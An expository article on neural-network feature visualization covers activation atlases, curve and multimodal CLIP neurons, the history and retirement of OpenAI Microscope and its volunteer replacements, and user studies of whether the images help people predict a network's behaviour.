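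1. Run one million randomly chosen training images through the network up to one layer. For each image, record the activations of all the channels at one random position, avoiding the edges. In mixed4c, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. Place each list as a point on a flat map, so that similar lists end up close together. The team mostly used a program called UMAP for this.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
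4. Use feature visualization to make a small image for each average.
5. Label each cell with the class it supports most. The program estimates this by attribution, as in the two-pixel example, and averages the results over the cell.

The fourth step uses an unusual objective. Let v be the average for a cell and h the activations that the synthetic image produces at one position. The image should produce activations in roughly the same proportions as v. Maximizing the dot product h·v doesn't guarantee that, because a very strong response in one channel can make up for a missing response in another. The team instead maximized

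(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

which is the dot product multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v.

Suppose there are two channels and v is (1, 1). An image with activations (5, 0) has a dot product of 5 with v, and one with activations (2, 2) has a dot product of 4. Their cosines with v are about 0.71 and 1, so with n = 1 the objective is about 3.5 for the first image and 4 for the second. The image that excites both channels therefore scores higher.

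### What the atlases showed

In the atlas for mixed4c, animal heads fill one corner. Below them are patches of fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground. Further down there are no animals, only bare ground and then beaches and water. Many of the water images have labels such as "starfish", "sea lion" or "hippopotamus" although no animal is visible. The network evidently uses the background as evidence for the animal.

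Another area shows people, even though ImageNet has very few categories for them. It does have labels for things people hold, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". Nearly all the people in these images have similar skin color, which Carter and colleagues suspected reflects the training photographs.

Atlases of successive layers show the progression from edges to objects in more detail. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals, while mixed4b already has separate areas for animals and people. In mixed4c, sand and water have separate images that both support the class "sandbar", and by mixed5b a single image combines them. In mixed4d, the main support for the class "fireboat" comes from windows, cranes and water. Windows alone support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the network has to use the rest of the scene to tell the two apart.

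An activation atlas contains only the activations that the sampled photographs produce, and different settings for UMAP or the grid give a different map. Averaging can hide a feature if the grid cells are too large. The maps of two layers don't line up, so a reader has to find the matching areas by eye. The class labels are nearly arbitrary in early layers, where a texture has little consistent effect on the final scores.

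### Noodles in a frying pan

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compare two classes. These show only the activations that matter to either class, with those favoring one class on the left and those favoring the other on the right. In the comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", one image on the wok side looked like noodles, and its strongest label was "carbonara". This suggested that the network partly identifies woks by the food in them, perhaps because the training set has more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

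The team tested this by pasting a picture of noodles into a corner of a frying-pan photograph. This fooled the network 45% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*.

A similar comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark" contained an image that seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's label to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

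In a broader test, the team tried ten such patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five images, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size for each image. Covering part of a photograph might itself change the label, so the team compared each patch with a patch of random noise.

The synthetic images gave people the idea to try noodles and baseballs, but only the pasted patches showed that these affect the label. The team chose the examples, tested one network and found that many of the other images in the atlases didn't lead to a working patch. Patches that a computer optimizes to fool a network succeed far more often but can be hard to interpret, whereas the noodle and baseball patches came from a person's explanation of what the network had learned.

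### Evidence that curve detectors detect curves

In March 2020 Olah's team began the Circuits series, which studied small groups of neurons in much more detail. The team used "feature" to mean something that a neuron or a mixture of neurons detects, and "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them. After looking at neurons for thousands of hours, they believed that most features were understandable, but they acknowledged that other researchers did not share this view.

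In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a family of ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They chose curve detectors as a test case because these fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts that networks contain, and detectors for ears or faces, which many doubt. Curves are also easy to draw with a program.

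Every synthetic picture made for these neurons showed a curve, even when the team used the diversity term to encourage other patterns. This is good evidence that curves themselves excite the neurons, rather than something that accompanies curves. The pictures also showed short lines sticking out from the curve like the teeth of a comb, which the team hadn't expected and couldn't explain. The lines might help the network with wheel spokes, clock markings or fur, or just be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors.

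A picture of what most strongly activates a neuron doesn't show what causes weaker activations, which are much more common. The team therefore studied one neuron, channel 379 of mixed3b, which is active in only about 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and images with no curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, while curves facing the wrong way tended to push the neuron's activation far below zero before rectification.

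The weak activations were harder to interpret, because many came from patches that Cammarata had marked as having no curve. To judge how much these matter, the team multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 10 that occurs 100 times counts as much as one of 100 that occurs 10 times. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but 55% is far too low to show that the neuron responds only to curves.

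Many of the patches that most excited channel 379 showed clocks, so someone who saw only those might take it for a clock detector. The team used two methods to rule this out:

- They rotated photographs that excited one of the neurons. As its activation fell, the neuron for the next orientation became active. They plotted these changes as tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to show how a cell's response varies with one property of a stimulus.
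- They drew thousands of simple curves that varied in orientation and radius. Some of these plain drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the color or brightness made little difference.

The drawings showed a weakness that the synthetic pictures had not. Barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations. The neurons also responded somewhat to angles when one side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the response grew as the team rounded off the corner.

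The ten neurons don't cover every orientation equally well. Other neurons that respond to curves at two orientations fill part of the gap. Later work with sparse autoencoders, a way of finding meaningful mixtures of neurons, identified more curve detectors.

### Reading the weights

A curve detector in mixed3b gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each pair. When the two detectors respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the mixed3b neuron responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Mixed3a detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places, so a curve bending the opposite way lowers the mixed3b neuron's activation.

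If this explanation is right, a person should be able to build a curve detector from it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand and tested it on drawn curves. Its neurons responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of orientations and radii. This shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, although InceptionV1 also has many small weights whose purpose the team didn't know.

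Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) had independently reached a similar conclusion without synthesizing any pictures, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They tested a network's units as a neuroscientist would test cells in the brain, and found that many responded to the curvature of a shape's boundary wherever the shape appeared in the image.

The evidence for curve detectors is much stronger than for most units, but it took months to collect, when Cammarata and colleagues had expected to need a week. They argued that a synthetic picture and a set of top photographs are usually enough to identify a unit's main function, and that anyone could look these up on OpenAI Microscope in a few seconds. Their own first impression of the curve detectors turned out to be right.

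Channel 406 of mixed4a at first looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. The photographs showed that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is probably better to call it a detector of tilted circles.

### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen channels of mixed3a that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurry. People would probably be less likely to expect these in a vision network than curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues found them confusing at first.

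The synthetic pictures were especially useful here because the photographs have no obvious subject in common. The photographs that most strongly activated one of these channels included the mesh of a microphone, a hummingbird's head and a watermark. The synthetic pictures all had a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other, so the researchers knew what to look for in the photographs. The photographs, in turn, showed that the channels aren't simply boundary detectors. Many had a sharp object against a blurry background, but some had a change in texture with no object edge.

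The team then drew test patterns, varying their angle and how much finer one side was than the other. Each channel responded to a limited range of angles, and together the channels covered the full circle.

The weights explain how this works. The inputs to all of these channels fall into two groups, one that responds to fine patterns (H) and one that responds to smooth or coarse patterns (L). A simplified detector for a smooth left side and a detailed right side computes

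a = L(left) − H(left) − L(right) + H(right)

and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose that each group gives 3 for the kind of pattern it prefers and 0 for the other kind:

| Left side | Right side | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Detailed | 6 | 6 |
| Smooth | Smooth | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | Detailed | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | Smooth | −6 | 0 |

The real detectors use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements. In the next module, they mostly feed into units that detect object boundaries. A change from sharp to blurry is a useful clue to a boundary, especially when a photograph's background is out of focus.

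The bright green and magenta on the detailed side of the pictures probably do not mean that the channels detect those colors. Judging from the weights, the colors may appear because some of the inputs for fine patterns happen to respond slightly to them. An optimizer adds anything that raises the activation even a little, so a picture can give a minor preference as much space as the main one.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports similar channels in AlexNet and two later networks, at about the same relative depth. This supports the idea that different networks learn some of the same features, which Olah and colleagues had proposed on evidence they admitted was anecdotal. But these are simple features in early layers, so they are weak evidence that networks also share more complex features such as dog heads or cars.

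### A car detector and where it goes

Olah and colleagues applied the same approach to more complex objects. Channel 447 of mixed4c detects cars. Its inputs include channels 237, 373 and 491 of mixed4b, including a window detector and a wheel detector. The weights are arranged so that windows raise the car detector's activation when they are near the top of the patch, and wheels raise it when they are near the bottom.

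Feature visualization made this circuit readable by letting people identify the channels as detectors for windows and wheels. The weights alone show only that channel 447 has a positive connection to another numbered channel at certain positions. But a person who misread one of the pictures would also misunderstand the circuit. Editing the weights is a more direct test of the explanation. If it is correct, removing the connections from the window detector should reduce the response to windows at the top of a car while leaving the response to wheels intact.

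The next module, mixed4d, spreads information about cars over several channels that seem to be mainly dog detectors, and it has no equally clear car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets the network represent more features than it has neurons.

Consider three channels that each respond to a different kind of dog. The network can represent a car by activating all three at once:

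| Image | Three channels | Later car unit: sum − 2 | Later unit for first dog: first − second − third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of dog | (1, 0, 0) | −1, rectified to 0 | 1 |
| Car | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | −1, rectified to 0 |

Both later units give the right answer, though no channel is set aside for cars. The method fails if a dog and a car appear in the same place, but that is rare. In a real layer with hundreds of channels, features can overlap much less than in this example.

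### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. The standard example is channel 55 of mixed4e. Images optimized to be diverse showed cats, foxes and cars for this channel, and *Zoom In* describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

This channel's top photographs might include both cats and cars only because the two look alike in some way, such as eyes resembling headlights. The synthetic images made this unlikely. Some contained a complete cat's head with whiskers and others had the shiny metal and corners of a car, and neither is necessary to excite a unit that only detects a pair of bright circles. However, the diversity term can introduce irrelevant objects, so the team also needed the photographs to confirm that real cars excite the channel.

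A unit can respond to different-looking images without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a channel that responds to dogs' heads whether they face left or right. Over several layers, the network keeps separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and then combines them. A synthetic picture of the resulting channel correctly shows a dog's head, though with impossible geometry, but only the weights show that the network handles the two directions separately.

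Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for understanding a network from one picture per neuron. A single picture may be incomplete or a confusing mixture, as with the "grocery store" output. Even a full set of pictures doesn't make the connections easy to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them affects 25 pairs of meanings, and some of those pairs may matter only because they share a neuron with others.

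*Feature Visualization* had already suggested that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. *Zoom In* partly agrees, defining features as directions in activation space, which sometimes coincide with single neurons. A researcher can visualize any direction as easily as a neuron, but can't tell from the pictures which directions to choose.

### Neurons in CLIP that respond to words and images

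InceptionV1 learned from photographs that each had a single label. In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, which learned by matching images from the internet to their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image network and found units that each respond to one idea in many different forms.

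The best-known example is a Spider-Man neuron, which responds to photographs of someone in the costume, to comic-book drawings and to an image of the word "spider". The team compared it to a neuron that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues had found in a human patient in 2005, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. A unit for faces in InceptionV1 doesn't respond much to drawings or text.

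The team sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized CLIP model. They judged 76% of them, plus or minus 12 percentage points, to be interpretable and another 18% to be polysemantic but made up of recognizable parts. They could not interpret the remaining 6%. The team knew what they hoped to find, and based their judgments on synthetic images and on the photographs and English words, rendered as images, that most activated each neuron.

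The synthetic images sometimes contained information that the researchers didn't have. A picture for a neuron associated with South Africa included the word "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama. The researchers found the word without using a photograph of the show, but they had to look up what it meant.

For other neurons, the images that produced extreme activations were less informative about usual behavior. The team labeled more than 400 photographs for a neuron associated with part of Africa, without seeing their activations. The neuron responded most strongly to flags, country names and similar symbols. Its moderate responses, which are far more common, were related more to the ethnicity of the people shown. A picture made to maximize the activation would probably emphasize the symbols and leave out the link to ethnicity.

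OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports other troubling associations, including a "Middle East" neuron linked to terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America. Goh and colleagues treat these only as warning signs, because a neuron's response to an image doesn't show how the rest of the model uses that response.

CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighborhood, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron to visualize. They suspected that a direction or some more complicated combination of activations represents the city.

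### Faceted feature visualization

Neurons like the Spider-Man neuron are hard to show in one picture because they respond to photographs, drawings and words, which look very different. The diversity term encourages variety but doesn't let a researcher choose the kind of image. Goh developed faceted feature visualization to steer the picture toward a chosen theme, such as faces, text, logos or buildings.

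The researcher first collects images of the theme. As in the test of arms and dumbbells, a simple classifier then learns to separate their activations from those of ordinary images, here in one of the network's earlier layers. Its weights form a list w. The program then maximizes

f(g(x)) + w·( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

where g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer and f calculates the chosen neuron's activation from that list. The gradient ∇f shows how much each earlier activation affects the neuron, and ⊙ again means multiplying entry by entry.

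To see what the second term does, imagine a "happy" neuron and an earlier layer with just three units, for smiling mouths, noses and written letters. The neuron's activation is 2 × mouth + 3 × letters, so the gradient is (2, 0, 3). The classifier for faces has the weights (1, 1, −1), since mouths and noses are signs of a face and letters are not. The objective then rewards each unit as follows:

| Earlier unit | Ordinary objective | Adding w·g(x) | Faceted objective |
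|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Letters | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The ordinary objective favors letters. Adding the classifier's score w·g(x) would reward the program for drawing a nose, even though a nose has no effect on the neuron. The faceted objective rewards only the smile, because multiplying by the gradient removes anything that doesn't affect the neuron. In a real network f isn't a plain weighted sum, so the gradient changes with the image and the filtering is less exact. Goh and colleagues found that the faceted objective gave much better pictures than adding the classifier's score, and thought the filtering was probably the reason.

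The face pictures for the emotion neurons show smiles, tears and wide eyes. The researcher asked for a face, so getting one doesn't show that the neuron responds more to faces than to text. The expression is more informative, because the face theme includes every kind of expression and the neuron's activation has to favor one over the others. The team also picked whichever picture, ordinary or faceted, best illustrated each neuron, so the published set probably makes the neurons look clearer than a random set would. They had trouble getting feature visualization to work at all on the largest CLIP models and didn't know why.

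### Written labels that change the answer

If a neuron responds the same way to an object and to its written name, someone can mislead the network by writing the name on something else. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. The Decoder describes an example in which CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten "iPod" note.

They measured it by adding eight copies of a word or symbol to each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, always in the same places. A simple classifier that used CLIP's activations had labeled 74.2% of the images correctly before the text was there. An attack succeeded if the intended class became the top prediction for an image that hadn't already received that label:

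| Added text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team found some of these attacks by studying neurons, which also helped explain why the attacks work. One neuron responded to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs, which suggested a less obvious attack: dollar signs might make the model classify an image as a piggy bank. The team found others, including "shark", by trying short class names. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had proposed typographic attacks after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify images. The success rates come from testing the model's output directly, not from studying neurons.

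Later studies looked more closely at how such neurons affect what a model does. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found neurons in a language model that respond to particular things in images and showed that changing their activations can remove those things from the model's captions. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traced each neuron's influence through the layers that follow it. An important part of that influence was significant for fewer than 2% of images, so a neuron may have little effect on most images CLIP processes.

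## OpenAI Microscope, from its launch in 2020 to its retirement

Most claims in the Circuits articles are about particular numbered channels, and to check a claim, a reader has to see what the channel responds to. In April 2020 OpenAI launched a website for this, OpenAI Microscope. It showed ready-made pictures for the units of several well-known vision networks, so visitors could browse them without running code. OpenAI later retired the site, apparently without explaining why.

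### What the site contained

In its launch post, OpenAI called the networks in Microscope "model organisms", after the few species that biologists study in depth. The post gives the number of networks as eight in its first paragraph and nine further down. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) also gives eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* gives nine. VentureBeat named three of them: AlexNet, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and ResNet v2, which is from the same family as ResNet-50.

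InfoQ, a news site for software developers, reported that OpenAI kept the collection small because each network has hundreds of thousands of neurons and poses its own visualization problems. That number can't refer to channels, since InceptionV1 has fewer than 6,000 in its main layers and modules. It may refer to images, since VentureBeat reported millions in the whole collection, which works out to hundreds of thousands per network.

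A visitor chose a "location", the part of a network to view, and a "technique", which InfoQ likens to a type of lens. The site showed each network as a graph whose nodes, also called ops, stood for its layers. Each op contained hundreds of units, which OpenAI usually called neurons, although most were channels, such as channel 447 of mixed4c.

Synced lists four techniques: feature visualization, DeepDream images, top dataset examples and synthetic tuning curves. Most worked at only one level of the network. Feature visualization, for instance, applied to a single unit, not to a whole op. DeepDream's usual objective covers a whole layer, so its images suit an op better. The dataset examples were training images cropped to the part that produced the high activation.

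The tuning curves plotted how strongly a unit responded to each pattern in a family of artificial test patterns. The technique comes from neuroscience, and the Circuits team also used it on curve detectors. The other three techniques show only what excites a unit strongly, while a tuning curve also includes patterns that barely affect it. It is therefore a better check on a guess such as "this unit detects vertical edges", provided that someone has chosen the right family of patterns.

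Visitors to Microscope could only look at results computed in advance, whereas users of the Deep Visualization Toolbox could hold a book up to a webcam and watch the channels respond.

### Why OpenAI built it

The networks and Lucid, the library used to make the site's visualizations, were already public, so anyone with enough time and equipment could have produced the same kinds of pictures. OpenAI justified Microscope by arguing that hardly anyone would do this themselves.

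A researcher could look at a neuron within seconds if its picture was already on Microscope, instead of spending minutes generating one. This mattered most to someone who didn't yet know which neuron to look at. The loop in *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* takes about a minute per picture on a laptop, so one picture for every channel in InceptionV1 would take about four days. OpenAI said quick browsing helped its team discover unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors. This is plausible, because nobody had set out to find those detectors, and their fifteen channels are easier to notice in a gallery of the whole layer than one at a time.

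OpenAI also wanted to keep this research open to people without much computing power. Visualizing networks systematically could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and Microscope saved other researchers that time.

The third reason was that every neuron had its own link. OpenAI's example was the claim that channel 447 of mixed4c, the car detector from the previous section, is built from a wheel detector (channel 373 of mixed4b) and a window detector (channel 237). With links to all three, readers could judge the claim from the pictures. The links also showed which network the researcher meant. According to OpenAI, five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, and the same channel number can refer to quite different detectors in separately trained networks.

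Pictures alone could support only part of that claim. They could show whether channel 373 looks like a wheel detector, but not whether the car detector is built from it, which depends on the weights between the two. None of the launch coverage mentions Microscope displaying weights. A separate tool, the Weight Explorer, showed how each InceptionV1 neuron was connected to those in the layers before and after it.

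OpenAI wrote in the site's introduction, which VentureBeat and Analytics India Magazine both quote, that the site's main value was in providing "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing networks over the long term. OpenAI hoped the site would make the networks easier for neuroscientists to approach. The company also encouraged people to reuse the pictures, which VentureBeat reported were available under a Creative Commons license.

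### CLIP and other additions

OpenAI planned to add more networks and techniques within months. The best-documented addition was RN50x4, a CLIP model that OpenAI added in March 2021 with its work on multimodal neurons. RN50x4 is a version of ResNet-50 scaled up about four times. For every neuron in the model, the site offered feature visualizations, dataset examples and text feature visualization, a new technique that Gabriel Goh had developed. CLIP can compare text with images, so a program can search for strings of text that match what a neuron responds to.

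The addition involved moving Microscope to a different backend, the software that runs behind a website. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* credits Michael Petrov with helping Goh make the move and describes the technical challenges as difficult.

OpenAI's announcement identified CLIP neurons by number, so readers could look them up. Neurons 17, 202 and 310 appeared to count things, neurons 75, 122 and 587 responded to art styles, and neuron 1640 responded to signs that someone had digitally altered an image. Neuron 1257 responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which OpenAI compared to earlier photo-tagging incidents that it considered unacceptable. A public page was especially useful for a claim like this one, because outsiders could examine some of the evidence instead of relying on OpenAI's description of its own model.

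By late 2023 Microscope covered 13 vision models.

### How people used the site

The Circuits team built the site and was its most visible user. In its articles, the team pointed readers to Microscope for a quick look at a neuron. Synced reported that OpenAI invited visitors to share their discoveries in a chat group run by Distill, the journal that published the team's articles.

Other people used the pictures as a reference. In the student project mentioned above, for instance, the result was checked against Microscope's image of the same channel. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), an experiment on whether such pictures help people, cites the site's list of models.

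Neel Nanda, a researcher who mainly studies language models, recommended Microscope to newcomers in *200 COP in MI* (2023), a series of 200 open problems in interpretability. One project he suggested was looking for families of related neurons in the later layers of a network. The curve detectors are such a family in an early layer, and anyone who understands one more or less understands the rest. He thought later layers might contain families with more conceptual relationships, and that finding them would mostly involve "hunting around in Microscope".

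OpenAI doesn't seem to have published visitor numbers, so it is hard to tell how many people outside interpretability research used the site.

### What is known about its retirement

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced the end of Microscope, and neither the date nor the reason is public. The launch post was still online in August 2026, with no note that the site had closed. Nanda's recommendation suggests that the site was working in early 2023. It is unclear whether OpenAI decided to close Microscope or just stopped maintaining it.

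Several things changed around the site after 2020, and any of them could have contributed.

Some of the people behind Microscope left OpenAI, including Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. By 2023 Nanda was referring to "the old OpenAI interpretability team". But Olah's departure can't have ended the project by itself, since OpenAI lists Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter as Microscope's main contributors, and the site continued for at least two years after Anthropic's founding. Nick Cammarata, another contributor, was still at OpenAI in 2023.

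Distill, an online journal for interactive articles about machine learning, had published *Feature Visualization* and the Circuits series. On July 2, 2021, it stopped accepting new work and announced a one-year hiatus, which the editors said they might extend indefinitely (Distill, 2021). The editors were volunteers who had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article, and several had burned out. They were also mentoring authors whose work they might then have to reject, and critics objected when the editors published their own articles in the journal.

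The editors had also changed their minds about whether the journal was needed. They had founded it to help authors get academic credit for interactive articles. After four years, they concluded that open-minded institutions would value good articles wherever they appeared and that conservative ones weren't swayed by a journal's name. The main obstacle for authors was the amount of work and the rare mix of scientific and design skills that interactive articles require. The announcement, which Olah and Cammarata helped draft, let existing series such as Circuits continue. It doesn't mention Microscope, which belonged to OpenAI, and its most likely effect on the site was that fewer new articles would link to it.

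The software was getting old. Nanda told readers not to bother learning the old version of TensorFlow that Lucid needs. OpenAI created the public code for its CLIP visualizations in January 2021 and last changed it that March 21, less than three weeks after the article came out, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openai/clip-featurevis*. Old code makes it harder to add networks to a site like Microscope, but it is a weaker explanation for closing one, because a web server can keep displaying finished pictures long after the program that made them stops working.

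Meanwhile, most interpretability researchers turned to language models. Nanda described this shift in 2023 and agreed with it on balance, because he expected language models to matter more than image classifiers in the most powerful future systems. That year OpenAI released a viewer for all the neurons in its language model GPT-2, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reported. The viewer came out of a project Cammarata had started, and accompanied a study in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of GPT-2's neurons. Microscope's main technique doesn't carry over directly to language models, because it adjusts pixels in very small steps along a gradient, and words can't be changed in small steps.

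Researchers also began publishing doubts about the reliability of feature visualization in 2023, although nothing connects those doubts to OpenAI's decision.

The timing of these events suggests that fewer and fewer people at OpenAI had a reason to maintain Microscope. A more specific cause, such as hosting costs or a security review, would also fit the facts.

### What papers lost

Microscope's retirement matters little for papers that cite it as a whole. Readers of *Exemplary Natural Images*, for example, can no longer browse the collection it cites, but they can still understand the reference.

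Links to individual neurons are harder to replace. A reader who comes across "InceptionV1 4c:447" without a working link first has to find the right version of the network. They can then generate a new picture with a library such as Lucent, but it will differ in detail from the one the researchers saw. One new picture is enough to check a claim that the unit detects cars, but for a claim about a detail, such as the short lines sticking out from the pictures of curve detectors, the reader needs several pictures to see whether the detail keeps appearing.

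The top dataset examples take more work to recover, because someone has to run a large set of images through the network again. OpenAI had built the site partly to spare other researchers this work. The Creative Commons license would have let others keep a copy of the pictures. Distill's editors wanted to preserve their journal in its existing form, but they had no control over OpenAI's site.

### Independent replacements

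By 2026 volunteers had rebuilt parts of the collection:

| Collection | Network | Units | Synthetic images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V1 Microscope | InceptionV1 | 5,804 | One per unit | Ten per unit, each with a crop |
| CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset | CLIP RN50x4 | 2,560 | One per unit | Up to 100 per unit |
| Shin's playground | InceptionV1 | More than 1,500 | Six kinds | None mentioned |

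Akanksha Devkar published the first of these in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It is the closest to the original for InceptionV1. It has 5,804 channels, about the total in the network's three ordinary filtering layers and nine Inception modules, so it probably covers all of them. It uses Lucid's layer names, which suggests that its network is the version of InceptionV1 that Olah's team studied. For each channel, it shows a synthetic image and the ten ImageNet photographs that activated the channel most, in order. Each full photograph appears beside a crop of the region most responsible for the activation.

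Devkar's viewer doesn't offer tuning curves, DeepDream images or any other network. It shows only one synthetic image per channel, so it may miss some of what a unit responds to, though the ten photographs partly make up for that. The site carries a warning that its pictures are evidence about neurons, not definitive labels.

The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* is mainly a set of files for another program to display. Each file name records the image's rank and exact activation, so a researcher can see how quickly a neuron's response falls from the first image to the hundredth. The 2,560 neurons appear to come only from the last convolutional layer, where Goh and colleagues found most of their examples. If the numbering matches OpenAI's, a reader can still use the dataset to look up neuron 1257.

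The CLIP collection doesn't include the text visualizations that OpenAI had provided. All its dataset examples come from ImageNet, whose categories hardly cover famous people, emotions or religion, so the most revealing images for many CLIP neurons may be missing. The collection also isn't easy to use, because Hugging Face's built-in viewer fails to load the full dataset and the instructions still contain a placeholder where the owner's username should be.

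Youngjin Shin's playground, titled *Feature Visualization* like the 2017 article, is better for learning the method than for looking up neurons. It covers only part of InceptionV1, but visitors can compare objectives: a channel, a single neuron, a whole layer, a class score before or after softmax, and what seems to be a combination of units. They can check whether pre-softmax scores give better pictures, as Olah and colleagues reported.

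Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) links to another new viewer, which covers a retrained version of InceptionV1. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, changed the network's design using methods that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. With the same training data and model size, he judges 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer to be easily interpretable. The new network's neurons aren't the ones that the Circuits articles describe, so this viewer can't replace the articles' old links.

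Cammarata's essay also gives readers a new reason to examine the original neurons. *Zoom In* had presented the car detector's connections to several dog channels as an example of superposition. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks they misinterpreted it, because nothing in the later layers uses that combination of channels. He attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's later layers mostly to flaws in the model's design, and says weak interpretability tools made it look worse. Anyone can look at the dog channels again in Devkar's viewer, but settling the disagreement requires the model's weights, because it is about what the next layers do with those channels.

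## Do the images help people predict what a network will do? Experiments from 2020 to 2024

In a viewer such as Microscope, people look at pictures of a unit and decide what it detects, usually without finding out whether they are right. A picture can seem clear and still give them the wrong idea. Until 2020, most of the evidence that the pictures help came from the judgment of the researchers who made them.

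A stricter test is to ask people to predict which of two new photographs will activate a unit more. Someone who knows what the unit responds to should be able to answer, and running the network shows whether they are correct. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed this kind of test, called forward simulation, in 2017. The test needs a comparison group, because people might do just as well with a simpler explanation or with none.

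With two options, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, so the scores can look better than they are. Suppose a person knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected accuracy is

p = k + (1 − k)/2

so k = 2p − 1, and an accuracy of 80% corresponds to knowing the answer 60% of the time. Real people are often partly sure, but the formula helps in comparing tests with different numbers of options.

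### Synthetic images against photographs

Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen ran the first such test on units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They gave feature visualization favorable conditions by using InceptionV1 and making the synthetic images with Lucid and the 2017 recipe.

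Each trial tested one channel. In the main version, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated the channel strongly, and the other showed nine that activated it as little as possible. The references were either synthetic images, made by maximizing or minimizing the activation, or ImageNet photographs from the two ends of the channel's activation range. Two more photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end, and the participant chose the one they thought activated the channel more. The program then showed the correct answer.

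| Experiment | Participants | Reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 experts | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Second | 10 experts, 13 others | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| Second | The same | One strong | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

The margins are two standard errors. In the first experiment, which covered 45 channels, participants did little better than chance without reference images, so the synthetic images did help them. By the formula above, they knew the answer in about 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. Their correct answers were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

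Borowski and colleagues had included top dataset examples, the photographs that most activate a channel, as a simple baseline. They were surprised that these helped people predict the channel's responses to ordinary photographs better than synthetic images did. The result matters because top dataset examples take much less work to produce than synthetic images.

One objection is that the test favored photographs, because participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want explanations of how networks handle natural images. That justifies the comparison, but participants may still have been matching colors or scenes without forming any idea of what the channel detects.

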